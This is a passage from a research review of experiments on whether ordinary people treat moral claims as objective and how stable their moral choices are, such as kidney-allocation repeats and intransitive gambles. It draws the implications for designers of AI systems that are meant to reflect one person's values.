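Goodwin and Darley also checked whether each student was consistent. Only 13 of the 50 gave all eight ethical statements the same status (calling one statement true and rejecting another as false counted as the same). Carelessness alone could produce a count like that, but not the pattern of answers. Someone who thinks every moral claim is true or false but presses the wrong button 15% of the time has only a 27% chance of getting through eight statements without a slip, close to the 26% of students who were consistent. But careless slips would be about as common for robbery as for abortion, and the students' answers differed greatly between the two.

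The new wording in the second experiment raised the figures for every statement in the table. The figure for robbery rose from 61% to 83%, so neither number is a reliable measure of how many students really are objectivists about robbery. But the order of the issues hardly changed, and only 9 of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements.

For the disagreement task, the experimenter went through each student's ratings and picked five statements on which that student had a strong view. Two of these were ethical, and there was one of each other kind. In the first experiment, the average scores on the three-point scale were:

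- 2.91 for facts;
- 2.56 for ethical statements;
- 2.00 for conventions;
- 1.34 for taste.

Goodwin and Darley's conclusion that people treat ethical beliefs as almost as objective as facts is too broad for what they measured. The experimenter chose statements on which the students felt strongly, so 84% of the students were asked about cheating and 96% about either robbery or gunfire. None were asked about abortion or stem-cell research. The average of 2.56 therefore comes from answers about a few clear wrongs. When Goodwin and Darley adjusted for how strongly the students agreed with each statement, the gap between ethics and conventions was no longer statistically significant.

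Goodwin and Darley also asked the students what they thought caused the disagreement. In 7 of 102 answers, the student thought the other person had a different situation in mind. One thought the other person had pictured police firing on the street to catch a criminal. Goodwin and Darley discarded these answers, and halfway through the experiment they replaced the statement about gunfire with the one about robbery, which was less open to such readings.

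A third experiment, with 247 students, used short stories about a man who gives a tenth of his income to charity, a woman who gives a friend a false alibi, and a woman who has an abortion. The students' objectivism scores for the three stories were only weakly correlated, so a student's objectivism about the alibi was a poor predictor of objectivism about the abortion.

Students also differed in how objectivist they were overall. In the first experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked what supported the students' moral beliefs. Three of the possible answers were that a supreme being ordained them, that every good person holds them, and that society could not survive without them. Students who picked none of these averaged 1.5 on the ethical statements, and students who picked all three averaged 2.81. A designer who knows that a person is religious might therefore guess that she will give more objectivist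 answers than most people, but would not know on which issues.

### Which issues count as moral

Someone who calls the statement about abortion an opinion might not regard abortion as a moral issue. She could then be an objectivist about everything she considers moral, and her answers would vary only because Goodwin and Darley counted some issues as moral that she does not.

Wright, Grandjean and McWhite (2013) tested this by letting participants decide which statements were moral, then asking them Goodwin and Darley's two questions. The participants drew the boundary somewhat differently. Wright and Sarkissian report that they did not see donating to charity as a moral issue, which may partly explain why so few Princeton students called that statement true. They did see abortion and assisted suicide as moral issues, but still treated them as less objective than robbery and discrimination.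 Pölzler and Wright report that the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85% across the statements that participants mostly classified as moral.

The variation was again within individuals. Pölzler reports that 34 of 47 participants varied in one experiment by Wright's group, and all 63 did in another.

### What other people think

One obvious difference between robbery and abortion is that only abortion is debated in public. Goodwin and Darley (2012), in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, examined whether people are more likely to say a moral question has one right answer when they think many others share their view. Across issues, the correlation between perceived agreement and objectivist answers was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Wright's group found a much weaker correlation of 0.36.

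A correlation between perceived agreement and objectivist answers could arise because people who regard something as an objective truth expect others to recognise it. So Goodwin and Darley also ran an experiment that varied how much agreement participants thought there was. According to the summary in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), participants who believed that more people agreed gave more objectivist answers.

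Moss and colleagues find this puzzling. If murder is objectively wrong, it is presumably wrong no matter how many people think so. A relativist has no obvious reason to care how many people agree either. She may think murder is wrong because her society condemns it, but it doesn't follow that the condemnation turns a relative truth into an objective one.

Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, reply that agreement can be evidence. If ten witnesses independently say that the getaway car was red, the best explanation is usually that it was red. If they name ten different colours, they may not all have seen the same car. Similarly, people may infer from wide agreement on a moral question that it has a single answer, and from lasting disagreement that it does not. In several experiments, they found that people do use agreement to infer whether a moral claim is universally true.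 Even people who rejected universal truth still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken.

A person can change her answer about whether a moral question has one right answer without changing her view of the act itself. For example, someone who moves from a town where everybody opposes assisted suicide to one where people argue about it may stop saying that the question has one right answer, but still oppose assisted suicide as firmly as before. An AI designer who recorded only her first answer, or only her view of assisted suicide, would miss the change.

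### Judges from far away

In Goodwin and Darley's experiments, the person who disagreed was another participant, presumably a student at the same university. This makes it hard to tell a cultural relativist from an objectivist. Suppose Nora thinks her community's standards settle the question of abortion. If someone from that community contradicts her, she will conclude that one of them has misunderstood those standards, so she will answer as an objectivist would.

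Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, compare this with the seasons. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, one of them is wrong. If an American and an Australian disagree, both can be right. To see whether people think of morality in this way, Sarkissian and colleagues gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two disturbing cases. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and somebody else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the group, that other judge was:

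- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college;
- a member of the Mamilons, an invented warrior tribe in the Amazon rainforest;
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The students rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern.

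In both of these studies each student saw only one kind of judge, so the averages compare different people. A third study is more informative about individuals, because 61 students rated all three kinds. In other research, people who saw such versions side by side evened out their answers if they regarded the difference as a bias. These students' averages still differed (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), so at least some of them must have thought that the judge's identity mattered.

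Participants weren't relativists about everything. In another study, average agreement that somebody must be wrong was 5.5 when a Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. It was 3.3 when the Mamilon saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, or with going shopping after promising to take a sick child to surgery.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected a simpler explanation. As with the discarded answers about gunfire, participants may have imagined that the tribesman and the alien were judging a different act. A Mamilon might take the stabbing for a ritual to which the victim had consented. Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and found the same decline, with averages of 5.8 for the student, 4.9 for the Mamilon and 4.3 for the Pentar. They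 then asked participants whether the other judge understood that the victims did not want to be hurt. Agreement fell in the same order, from 5.7 to 4.5 and 3.4.

Next they rewrote the cases to exclude such misunderstandings. The child was now healthy, and the passer-by was innocent and unwilling. The other judge thought that the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants chose between three answers: only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. 82% chose the first answer when the other judge was an American student. The figure was 74% for the Mamilon, which was not significantly lower, and 53% for the Pentar.

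Sousa and colleagues had described the alien Pentars as feeling neither pleasure nor pain, and some participants explained that such a being could not tell right from wrong. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, varying whether the Pentar could feel pain and whether it knew that being stabbed causes people pain they do not want. When it knew this, 74% of participants thought that only one judge was correct if the Pentar could feel pain itself, and 70% did if it could not. When it neither felt pain nor understood it, only 48% did.

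Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that misunderstanding accounts for much of the apparent relativism. Moss and colleagues also find the rebuttal convincing. But even with a Pentar that understood pain but could not feel it, 23% of participants still gave the relativist answer that both judges were correct about the stabbing. Since each participant judged only one case, these experiments do not show whether one person would answer differently for different judges, as the students in Sarkissian's third study did.

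Sousa and colleagues hypothesize that people are objectivists about harm they perceive as unjust, not about all of morality. In the scenario for their last experiment, a Mamilon suffocates his young child, a common practice in his tribe. When the child was healthy but unattractive, 92% of participants agreed with an outsider who called the act "inherently wrong" whatever the culture. When the child was in pain and almost certain to die of a contagious disease, 37% agreed. The second figure does not measure relativism, because some of the remaining 63% presumably thought the killing was justified, which an objectivist can also think. Still, the hypothesis fits the results from Princeton, where participants gave the most objectivist answers about gunfire, robbery and cheating.

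### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

A person's answer may also depend on the conversation she has just had. In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity* (Fisher, Knobe and colleagues, 2017), some participants discussed a topic competitively, to win, and others cooperatively, to learn. Those who had cooperated were less inclined to agree that there was an objective truth about the topic. Follow-up experiments indicated that the participants' attitude to the argument caused the difference.

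It is unclear whether arguing to win made people more objectivist, arguing to learn made them less so, or both. According to Moss and colleagues, Fisher's team did not ask participants for their views before the conversation, but took a baseline from separate groups of people. For designers, the main implication is that an assistant that challenges a person's moral views in an interview may record more objectivist answers than one that explores them with her.

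Moss and colleagues think one explanation may cover several of these effects. Saying that both sides can be right shows that a person tolerates disagreement, while saying that only one side can be right shows that she will stand by her view, and which impression is more useful depends on who is listening. In their experiments, participants judged relativists to be more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, but less serious about morality. When asked to answer in whatever way would impress a particular person, participants answered differently depending on whether that person shared their moral view.

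But people who can adjust their answers to an audience do not necessarily do so in an ordinary survey. When participants learned only that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them, their answers did not change. Moss and colleagues allow that the participants may not have cared about the evaluation. Until somebody finds an effect when participants do care, the idea that people adjust their survey answers to an audience remains plausible but has little direct support.

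### Other countries and repeated studies

Much of this evidence comes from American students, who may not be typical. Wright and Sarkissian describe a study by Beebe and Sackris in which people aged 17 to 29 gave more relativist answers than younger teenagers or older adults, so student samples may exaggerate how common such answers are. It is less clear that they exaggerate the contrast between robbery and abortion.

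Beebe, Qiaoan, Wysocki and Endara (2015) extended the research to samples from China, Poland and Ecuador. Pölzler and Wright list their study among those that found a good deal of variation within individuals. As in the American studies, people gave more objectivist answers on issues where they held a strong view, and on issues where they thought most of their society agreed.

How many people say that some moral questions have one right answer and others don't depends partly on how many issues they are asked about, since two issues give them little chance to vary. In experiments by Cova and Ravat, participants considered either two or four moral issues, and Pölzler reports that almost a third of them gave mixed answers. Goodwin and Darley asked students about eight issues and found mixed answers in 74% of them in their first experiment and 88% in their second. These percentages therefore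 don't estimate how many people are metaethical pluralists. If a designer asks someone about three issues and gets three objectivist answers, that person might still answer differently about a fourth.

Psychology findings often fail to replicate, and researchers in one large collaborative project could reproduce only about 36% of those they tested. Pölzler and Wright are unsure whether some of the experiments meant to shift people's answers would hold up, such as those that remind participants of God or of their own death. They are much more confident that the same person gives objectivist answers on some moral issues and non-objectivist answers on others, a pattern several studies have found using both Goodwin and Darley's questions and different ones. Their main doubt is whether the questions capture what philosophers mean by objectivism.

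## Whether those answers show beliefs about moral truth

A student who says that neither side has to be mistaken about abortion may be a relativist, or she may have answered a different question from the one she was asked. Bush and Moss (2020) argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most participants in this research misunderstand what the researchers are asking. If so, successful replications don't solve the problem, because people can misunderstand a question in the same way every time.

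The questions are hard. In Bush and Moss's experience, philosophy students often still confuse the relevant positions after weeks of teaching, while survey participants usually get a paragraph or less of explanation. The questions are also easy to confuse with simpler ones. Someone may think that a gesture is wrong in a country where it is an insult and harmless elsewhere, and conclude that morality depends on the culture. But she may be applying one universal rule, that people should not needlessly insult each other, which an objectivist can also apply.

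### What participants thought the question was

Bush and Moss reexamined 100 of the Princeton students' explanations of why the other person disagreed, to see whether the student had attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views. By Bush's count, 41% had. One wrote that the other person "may have different values than I do". Another 44% gave some other explanation, often that the other person was thinking of a special case, such as a bank robbery in extreme circumstances. The remaining 15% were unclear. One student wrote only "Education, cultural background, financial situation", which could explain almost any disagreement. Goodwin and Darley had discarded only 7 explanations on these grounds.

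Sorting such remarks takes judgment, and the percentages depend on Bush's alone. But even if every student in the unclear group understood the question, 44% of the explanations would still suggest a misunderstanding.

This misunderstanding doesn't explain why students treated robbery and abortion differently. A student who imagines a justified robbery will conclude that neither side is mistaken, so she will look less objectivist about robbery than she is. If anything, that narrows the gap between robbery and abortion.

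Another misunderstanding could create the gap. James Beebe gave people the disagreement task using matters of fact, including some that nobody can check. Bush and Moss report that 45% of the American participants said two people could both be correct if they disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. With the same or similar questions, the figures were 53% in China, 48% in Poland and 53% in Ecuador. Among the Americans, 44% said both could be correct about whether the number of stars in the universe is even, but only 8% said so about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles.

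Caesar either drank wine that day or he didn't, and it is hard to believe that half of all people think otherwise. More likely, these people meant that either side might be right, since nobody knows. Children sometimes say so outright. In the study about hitting and kicking, children also considered two people who disagreed over why a dog hadn't eaten its food. Among the nine-year-olds, 66% cited uncertainty to explain their answers. One child said that both could be right "because there's no way to know for sure".

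People who understand the disagreement task this way will say that only one side can be right about robbery, an issue they feel certain about, and that both can be right about assisted suicide, an issue they don't feel certain about. They will look like metaethical pluralists without having any view about moral truth. Bush and Moss think this could also explain why people give more objectivist answers on issues where they see wide agreement, since agreement makes them more certain.

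Uncertainty can't fully explain these answers, though. Goodwin and Darley gave students the disagreement task only for statements they had strong views on. And 75% of Beebe's American participants said that both people could be correct about whether exercise helps people lose weight, a question researchers can investigate. Perhaps they meant that it helps some people and not others.

Asking people directly about objectivity doesn't solve the problem, because they may not understand the word as intended. Fisher's team, who compared arguing to win with arguing to learn, asked participants whether a question had an "objectively true" answer. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults to explain in their own words what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Bush judged that 3 of them gave the intended meaning, that moral truth doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, while Moss judged that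 none did. Another 23 answers were closer to the opposite, for example that moral truth is objective because everyone has different views about it. Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is an ordinary meaning of the word.

Bush and Moss marked these answers strictly. They had doubts even about "it's a fact, not an opinion", because relativists also believe in moral facts of a kind. Defining a word is also harder than using the idea behind it, and many people who couldn't define "valid" can spot a bad argument. So the result undermines surveys that rely on the word "objective" more than surveys that ask whether two people can both be right.

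People can also misinterpret plain statements. In a supplementary experiment, Moss and colleagues showed participants answers from two people, an objectivist and a relativist, who each stated that their view applied to all moral issues, but 42% of participants thought that at least one of the two was talking about only some moral issues.

A participant may understand the disagreement task perfectly and still be a relativist who, like Nora, answers as an objectivist would. Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, points out that when two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is mistaken, but only because of a convention. Beebe used the task for years but now thinks it measures only whether people believe two judgments can both be true, not what they think makes one of them false.

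Jennifer Wright therefore asked participants explicitly whether each individual's attitudes determine if an act is wrong, the community's attitudes do, or the act is wrong whatever anyone thinks. The issues included theft, adultery, cannibalism and selling children on the internet. Even with this much clearer question, 78% of participants still gave objectivist answers on some issues but not on others, according to Beebe.

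### A survey that teaches the question first

Before questioning participants, Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, taught them the difference between a moral judgment, such as that eating meat is wrong, and a claim about what morality is. They asked participants to set their moral judgments aside, tested whether they had understood, and repeated the explanation to those who made mistakes.

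The survey offered six positions. Two counted as objectivist: that moral facts are independent of what anybody thinks, and that they depend on God's will. (God's will is also a state of mind, but most philosophers who define objectivism make an exception for it.) The other four were that moral facts depend on the culture, that they depend on the individual, that moral claims try to state moral facts but there are none, and that moral claims only express feelings or attitudes.

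In one of the abstract tasks, participants chose whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition, or exclamations such as "Yeah!" The concrete tasks used ten statements on subjects such as abortion, adultery, the death penalty and the price of drugs. Participants first marked which ones they considered moral statements, then answered questions about only those.

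The most important change was to the disagreement task. Participants first considered two people from the same culture. If they said that one was right and the other wrong, they then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with most people at home. Their answers determined how Pölzler and Wright classified them:

| Two people from the same culture | Two people from different cultures | Classification |
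|---|---|---|
| One is right, one is wrong | One is right, one is wrong | Objectivist |
| One is right, one is wrong | Both are right | Cultural relativist |
| Both are right | Not asked | Individual subjectivist |
| Both are wrong | Not asked | Error theorist |
| Neither is right or wrong | Not asked | Non-cognitivist |

A third case, in which God had given the two people different commands, separated the objectivists who rely on God's will from the rest.

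Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people, some online and some at an American college. They excluded 55 for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing, or copying explanations from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 gave non-objectivist answers 77% of the time on the abstract tasks and 89% of the time on the concrete ones. They classed participants as consistent if all of their abstract answers and at least 90% of their concrete answers were of the same kind. By this standard, 59 people were consistently non-objectivist and nobody was consistently objectivist.

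These figures are far from those of earlier studies, and Pölzler and Wright tested whether scoring explained the difference by scoring their own data in the older way. They counted as an objectivist everyone who said that one of two people from the same culture was right, regardless of their answers to follow-up questions about different cultures. This change in scoring alone raised the share of objectivist answers on the concrete issues from 11% to 40%, since the participants and their answers were the same.

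Some participants may have had another reason for changing their answer. Sousa's team found that people often excuse a judge from a distant culture because they suspect the judge has misunderstood the act. A participant who says both people are right about harsh punishment of children may be picturing two different punishments. The old scoring overcounted objectivists, and the new scoring may therefore overcount relativists.

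The ranking of the issues changed too. At Princeton, many more students had called the statement about racial discrimination true than the one about abortion. In the new survey, 14% of answers about abortion were objectivist, compared with 2% for racial discrimination and none for adultery. The highest share was 28%, on whether men who violently punish their children are cruel. Pölzler and Wright had worded the statement on discrimination as a denial that it is wrong, which may have confused some people, but that can't explain the result for adultery.

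Participants still varied in what kind of non-objectivist they were. On the concrete issues, 42% of answers indicated individual subjectivism and 24% cultural relativism. (The published breakdown adds up to 107%, so these figures are approximate.) Pölzler and Wright call this mixture "anti-realist pluralism", where "anti-realist" means what this report calls non-objectivist. The survey could not show whether people who hold this view think that their own beliefs settle some moral questions and their culture settles others, or that both have some influence on every question.

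One participant explained that morality depends on someone's own opinion and on "the culture they grew up in". A subjectivist or relativist might well write that, but so might an objectivist describing where people get their moral views. Bush and Moss find the same ambiguity in several other questionnaires, for example in an item stating that what is moral varies with context and society.

### Objections to the new survey

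The survey offered more ways to be a non-objectivist than an objectivist, and the imbalance is severe in the disagreement task. Someone who clicks at random there has a one-in-four chance of saying that one of the two people is right, and the same chance again when the cultures differ, so they will count as an objectivist about 6% of the time. Inattentive participants would therefore look like firm non-objectivists.

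But random clicking would also make "both are wrong" as common as "both are right" in the first case. Only 9% of the concrete answers indicated that both were wrong, while 42% indicated individual subjectivism. Pölzler and Wright also report a separate study in which people doing the same task gave mostly objectivist answers about scientific statements, so the task evidently allows people to express objectivist views.

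Pölzler and Wright excluded 32% of their participants, and it is hard to know how this affected the results. The people who remained had spent about 45 minutes on abstract questions and done reasonably well. They may enjoy thinking more than most people do, and people who enjoy thinking may be less inclined to objectivism. All were recruited in the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Even among those who remained, only 35% of the students and 69% of the online participants sorted all fourteen practice sentences correctly at the first attempt.

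Bush and Moss object that training people in philosophical concepts shows what they would think after some philosophy, not what they already think. Pölzler and Wright accept that reflection may have affected their results, but reply that without some teaching people may have no definite view to measure, and that such views may form only as people reflect. This reply is as worrying for an AI designer as the objection, because if the interview creates the belief, a different interview might have created a different one.

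Finally, the ten statements included nothing as extreme as murder or rape, which earlier studies suggest would draw the most objectivist answers.

### A test without teaching

In *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (2021), Wagner, Pölzler and Wright tried to measure people's views before prompting them to think about moral truth. They used an implicit association test, which measures how closely people connect ideas by how fast they sort words. In one round, participants pressed one key for moral terms such as "injustice" and taste terms such as "favorite food", and another key for scientific terms. In another round, the moral terms shared a key with the scientific ones. Someone who connects morality more closely with taste than with science should sort faster when moral and taste terms share a key.

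The 213 participants were faster when morality shared a key with taste or with social conventions, even for the words "rape" and "genocide". The sorting came before any explicit questions, so coaching can't explain the result.

The test may not measure beliefs about moral truth. Moral terms might be easier to group with terms for taste and manners simply because all three concern how people live, while the scientific terms included things like "reliable methods". Wagner and colleagues displayed the labels "Subjective" and "Objective" to draw attention to the intended contrast, but Bush and Moss's participants could not explain the word "objective". The speed scores also did not correlate with what the same people said when asked. For now, Wagner and colleagues recommend a cautious interpretation, on which the scores show only how closely people associate these groups of terms. A designer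 could not use the test to find out whether a particular person is an objectivist.

The explicit questions that followed are more informative. Participants considered whether raping a woman is wrong, whether there is a duty to help the needy, and whether Martin Luther King was admirably brave. They answered each question in three formats, by choosing a metaphor, judging a disagreement, and choosing a theory. Averaged over the formats, 70% of the answers about rape were objectivist, compared with 22% for each of the other two questions.

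In the disagreement format, Wagner and colleagues counted participants as objectivists only if they said that one side was wrong both in disagreements within a culture and in disagreements between cultures. Even so, 80% of participants counted as objectivists about rape. This is strong evidence that the near absence of objectivists in the earlier survey was partly due to its choice of issues. Across all three questions and formats, only about 5% of participants gave objectivist answers at least 80% of the time, and about 18% gave non-objectivist answers that often. The other 77% gave mixed answers, almost the same proportion as with Wright's clearer question.

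But the answers depended a good deal on the format. On rape, the share of objectivist answers was 80% in the disagreement format, 68% in the theory format and 53% in the metaphor format. The same people answered in every format, so at least 27% must have given an objectivist answer in the disagreement format and a non-objectivist one in the metaphor format, although they had no reason to change their minds about rape in between.

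### Why one person's answers differ

Explanations of this variation differ on how seriously to take the answers. Ayars and Nichols take them most seriously. If agreement is evidence that a question has one right answer, someone who is objectivist about robbery and relativist about abortion is drawing a reasonable conclusion from what she knows. On their view, her answers express beliefs, which she could correct if she learned she had misjudged how many people agree.

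A simple version of this account has trouble explaining answers to the Caesar question, because nobody would infer from a lack of agreement about what Caesar drank that there is no fact of the matter. Bush and Moss's explanation, that people are reporting uncertainty, fits both that case and the moral ones. But the two explanations could each be true of different people, or of one person on different issues.

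The philosopher Colebrook is more pessimistic. As Moss and colleagues explain, people's answers seem to depend on many things that have no rational connection to whether an issue is objective, and Colebrook concludes that the judgments are irrational. Suppose a woman says after a friendly conversation that both sides can be right about the death penalty, and after a heated one that only one side can. She may be sincere both times, but the tone of a conversation is no evidence about the death penalty. Colebrook can accept most of the same experiments as Ayars and Nichols, but they disagree about whether influences such as public agreement give people a reason for their answers or merely cause them.

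Moss and colleagues propose that the answers serve to signal tolerance or commitment, and their five studies support parts of this idea. In the third, 440 people judged imaginary respondents who took a stand on specific moral issues. They thought better of relativists' character than of objectivists' when the respondents disagreed with them on the issue, and worse when the respondents agreed.

In the fourth study, 352 people considered how to make a good impression on someone. When that person disagreed with them, 67% thought it more important to appear tolerant than committed to their values, compared with 21% when the person agreed.

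In the fifth study, with 1,094 participants, expecting to be evaluated did not change people's answers. Moss and colleagues suggest that participants may respond to the general climate of opinion instead of to one listener. That is reasonable, but the first four studies show only that people know, or can work out, what impression each answer makes.

Even if the signalling account is right, the answers may still be sincere. A person may have become tolerant of disagreement about abortion and express that feeling by saying that both sides can be right. A designer could usefully learn from her answer how she wants to treat people who disagree with her, but would be wrong to record the answer as a belief about truth.

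### Three readings of the same two answers

Suppose Marta tells the designer of her AI system that only one side can be right about theft, but both can be right about abortion.

On the most straightforward reading, Marta is a metaethical pluralist. She thinks theft is wrong whatever anyone believes, but that the question of abortion has no answer that holds regardless of belief. The best evidence that such people exist comes from the studies with clearer questions, in which over three quarters of participants gave mixed answers, and from the 80% who condemned both a fellow citizen and a foreigner for denying that rape is wrong. The designer could then treat theft as a question that has a ground truth in Marta's view. If the system helped her run a business in a country where people accept copying a competitor's designs, and she considered this theft, she would expect the system to refuse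 to copy them despite the local custom. For abortion, the system would need to know whose standards to apply.

Pölzler and Wright's results suggest a different reading, on which Marta is a non-objectivist about both issues, but in different ways. She thinks that her society settles whether something is theft and whether it is wrong, but that each person settles the question of abortion for herself. The system could behave exactly as on the first reading in Marta's own country, but not abroad, because she would accept that copying designs is permissible where the society permits it. A designer who asked only about two people from the same country would miss this difference. As an account of people in general, this reading has trouble explaining the answers about rape, but it may well be true of Marta and may be true of many people on less extreme issues.

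Marta may also have had no view about moral truth until the designer asked. *Schrödinger's Categories* (Bush, 2023) calls this the indeterminacy of folk metaethics, where "folk" means people without philosophical training. Bush and Moss's findings make it plausible, as do the different answers many people gave about rape in different formats. If Marta had no view, her two answers may reflect how certain she felt or how she understood the words. If the designer asks again with a metaphor and she answers differently, neither answer is mistaken, so no setting of the system should depend on her answers.

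Mixed answers alone can't show whether the first or the third reading is right, since both predict them. Asking the same people again months later, with the questions reworded, would help. If Marta's answers about theft stay the same however the questions are worded, but her answers about abortion change, the first reading may fit her answers about theft and the third her answers about abortion.

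A designer who works with one person can do several things that a large survey usually can't. Bush and Moss recommend interviews, in which Marta could explain why she thinks two people disagree. The designer can move the dispute to another country, as Pölzler and Wright did, and make clear that everyone involved understands the act. A question like the one about Caesar is a useful control. If Marta says that both people can be right about his wine, she probably means that either of them might be right, and the designer should not take the same words about abortion as a sign of relativism. Offering "I don't know who is right" as a separate answer would also help.

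The designer can also ask Marta about specific decisions, such as whether the system should decline to help with something that she condemns but the local people accept, and whether it should argue with her sister about abortion or leave the subject alone. Marta can answer these questions without a theory of moral truth. Bush and Moss allow that people who cannot grasp the philosophical positions may still sense that some moral issues are more like whether the earth is flat, and others more like whether chocolate is tasty. That sense may be enough to tell a system when to stand firm and when to give way, even if it doesn't show what Marta believes about moral truth.

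## Testing whether one person's moral choices are consistent

Marta makes a moral choice when she says whether the system should copy a competitor's designs abroad. A designer can check how consistent her choices are without deciding whether moral questions have right answers. The simplest test is to ask her the same question again. A second is to look for preferences that run in a circle, like the car buyer's. A third is to repeat a trade-off, varying how much of one thing she must give up to get another, and check whether a single value function could have produced all her answers. Researchers have tried all three tests on ordinary people, with very different results.

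### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. This is one of the pairs from their larger study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
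| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often a participant made their more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A sixteen times out of twenty is 80% stable. Someone who always clicks the option on the left would still average about 59% over twenty showings, because the measure counts whichever patient they happened to choose more often.

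For the pair in the table, participants chose A 63% of the time. Most of that split was disagreement between people, since the average participant departed from their own usual choice only 14% of the time. Across the three pairs that divided people, the rate was 12–14%. For three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, it was 1% or less. These figures come from 52 people, only five of whom were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In a smaller study with 19 people, the rate was 10% for the one pair that clearly divided them. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, which is higher than its tables show.)

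Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). A designer who asks her only once therefore has a fair chance of recording an answer she would not repeat.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients in this study also differed in traits such as drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, and did so more often when more features favored different patients. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for trolley-type dilemmas from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 8–20% of participants switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

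Carelessness explains little of this. In Boerstler's larger study, a confirmation window appeared after each choice, and participants went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. They also didn't rush their less usual answers, which for one pair took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues used Bradley and Terry's formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and participants' answers were less stable when these weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

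People also make mistakes in close comparisons when there is a correct answer. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the severity of the moral violations shown in a set of pictures. Later they saw the pictures in pairs and picked either the worse violation or the larger picture. Their moral choices contradicted their own earlier ratings more often when the ratings were close, just as they misjudged size more often when the sizes were close. The same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds of choice, although the brain activity differed. Misjudging the sizes doesn't mean the pictures have no size, and similarly, a person who wavers between two nearly equal patients may still have a ranking. She may also find the patients equally deserving, in which case choosing one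 today and the other tomorrow is consistent.

### Do the weights change?

A person could answer six repeated pairs the same way every time and still change how she weighs the features. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable because sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on 88–89% of pairs, seven to nine percentage points more than for the real participants.

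Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person did. The true difference between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others is probably larger, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions, and more data makes a model less erratic.

Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They also split participants at the median into stable and unstable, once by their repeated answers and once by their models. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, while the 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Personal AI models mispredicted the unstable group's choices 16 percentage points more often than the stable group's,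 and usually became less accurate as time passed after training. Because the researchers split participants at the median, the counts don't show how many people are unstable in absolute terms.

Some people change their minds within a single conversation. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which two participants, when asked for their reasons, reversed their view on whether a patient's dependents mattered. Another came to treat hours of work as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Such people would fail a repeat test because they had thought about the question.

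### Preferences that run in a circle

A sensible-sounding rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose a doctor gives a kidney to whichever patient would gain more years of life, but ignores differences of three years or less because the estimates are rough. In those cases he chooses whoever has waited longer. Patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 9, patient B would gain 12 and has waited 6, and patient C would gain 14 and has waited 3. The doctor picks A over B and B over C because of the waiting times, but C over A because a four-year difference is too large to ignore.

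Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described rules of this kind and designed five gambles to reveal them. The gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, with each step lowering the prize by 25 cents and raising the chance by 1 in 24. The change in chance at each step was hard to see on the discs that displayed it. Eighteen Harvard students tried a short version, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers tended to be circular. These eight chose between every pair of gambles twenty times over five weeks.

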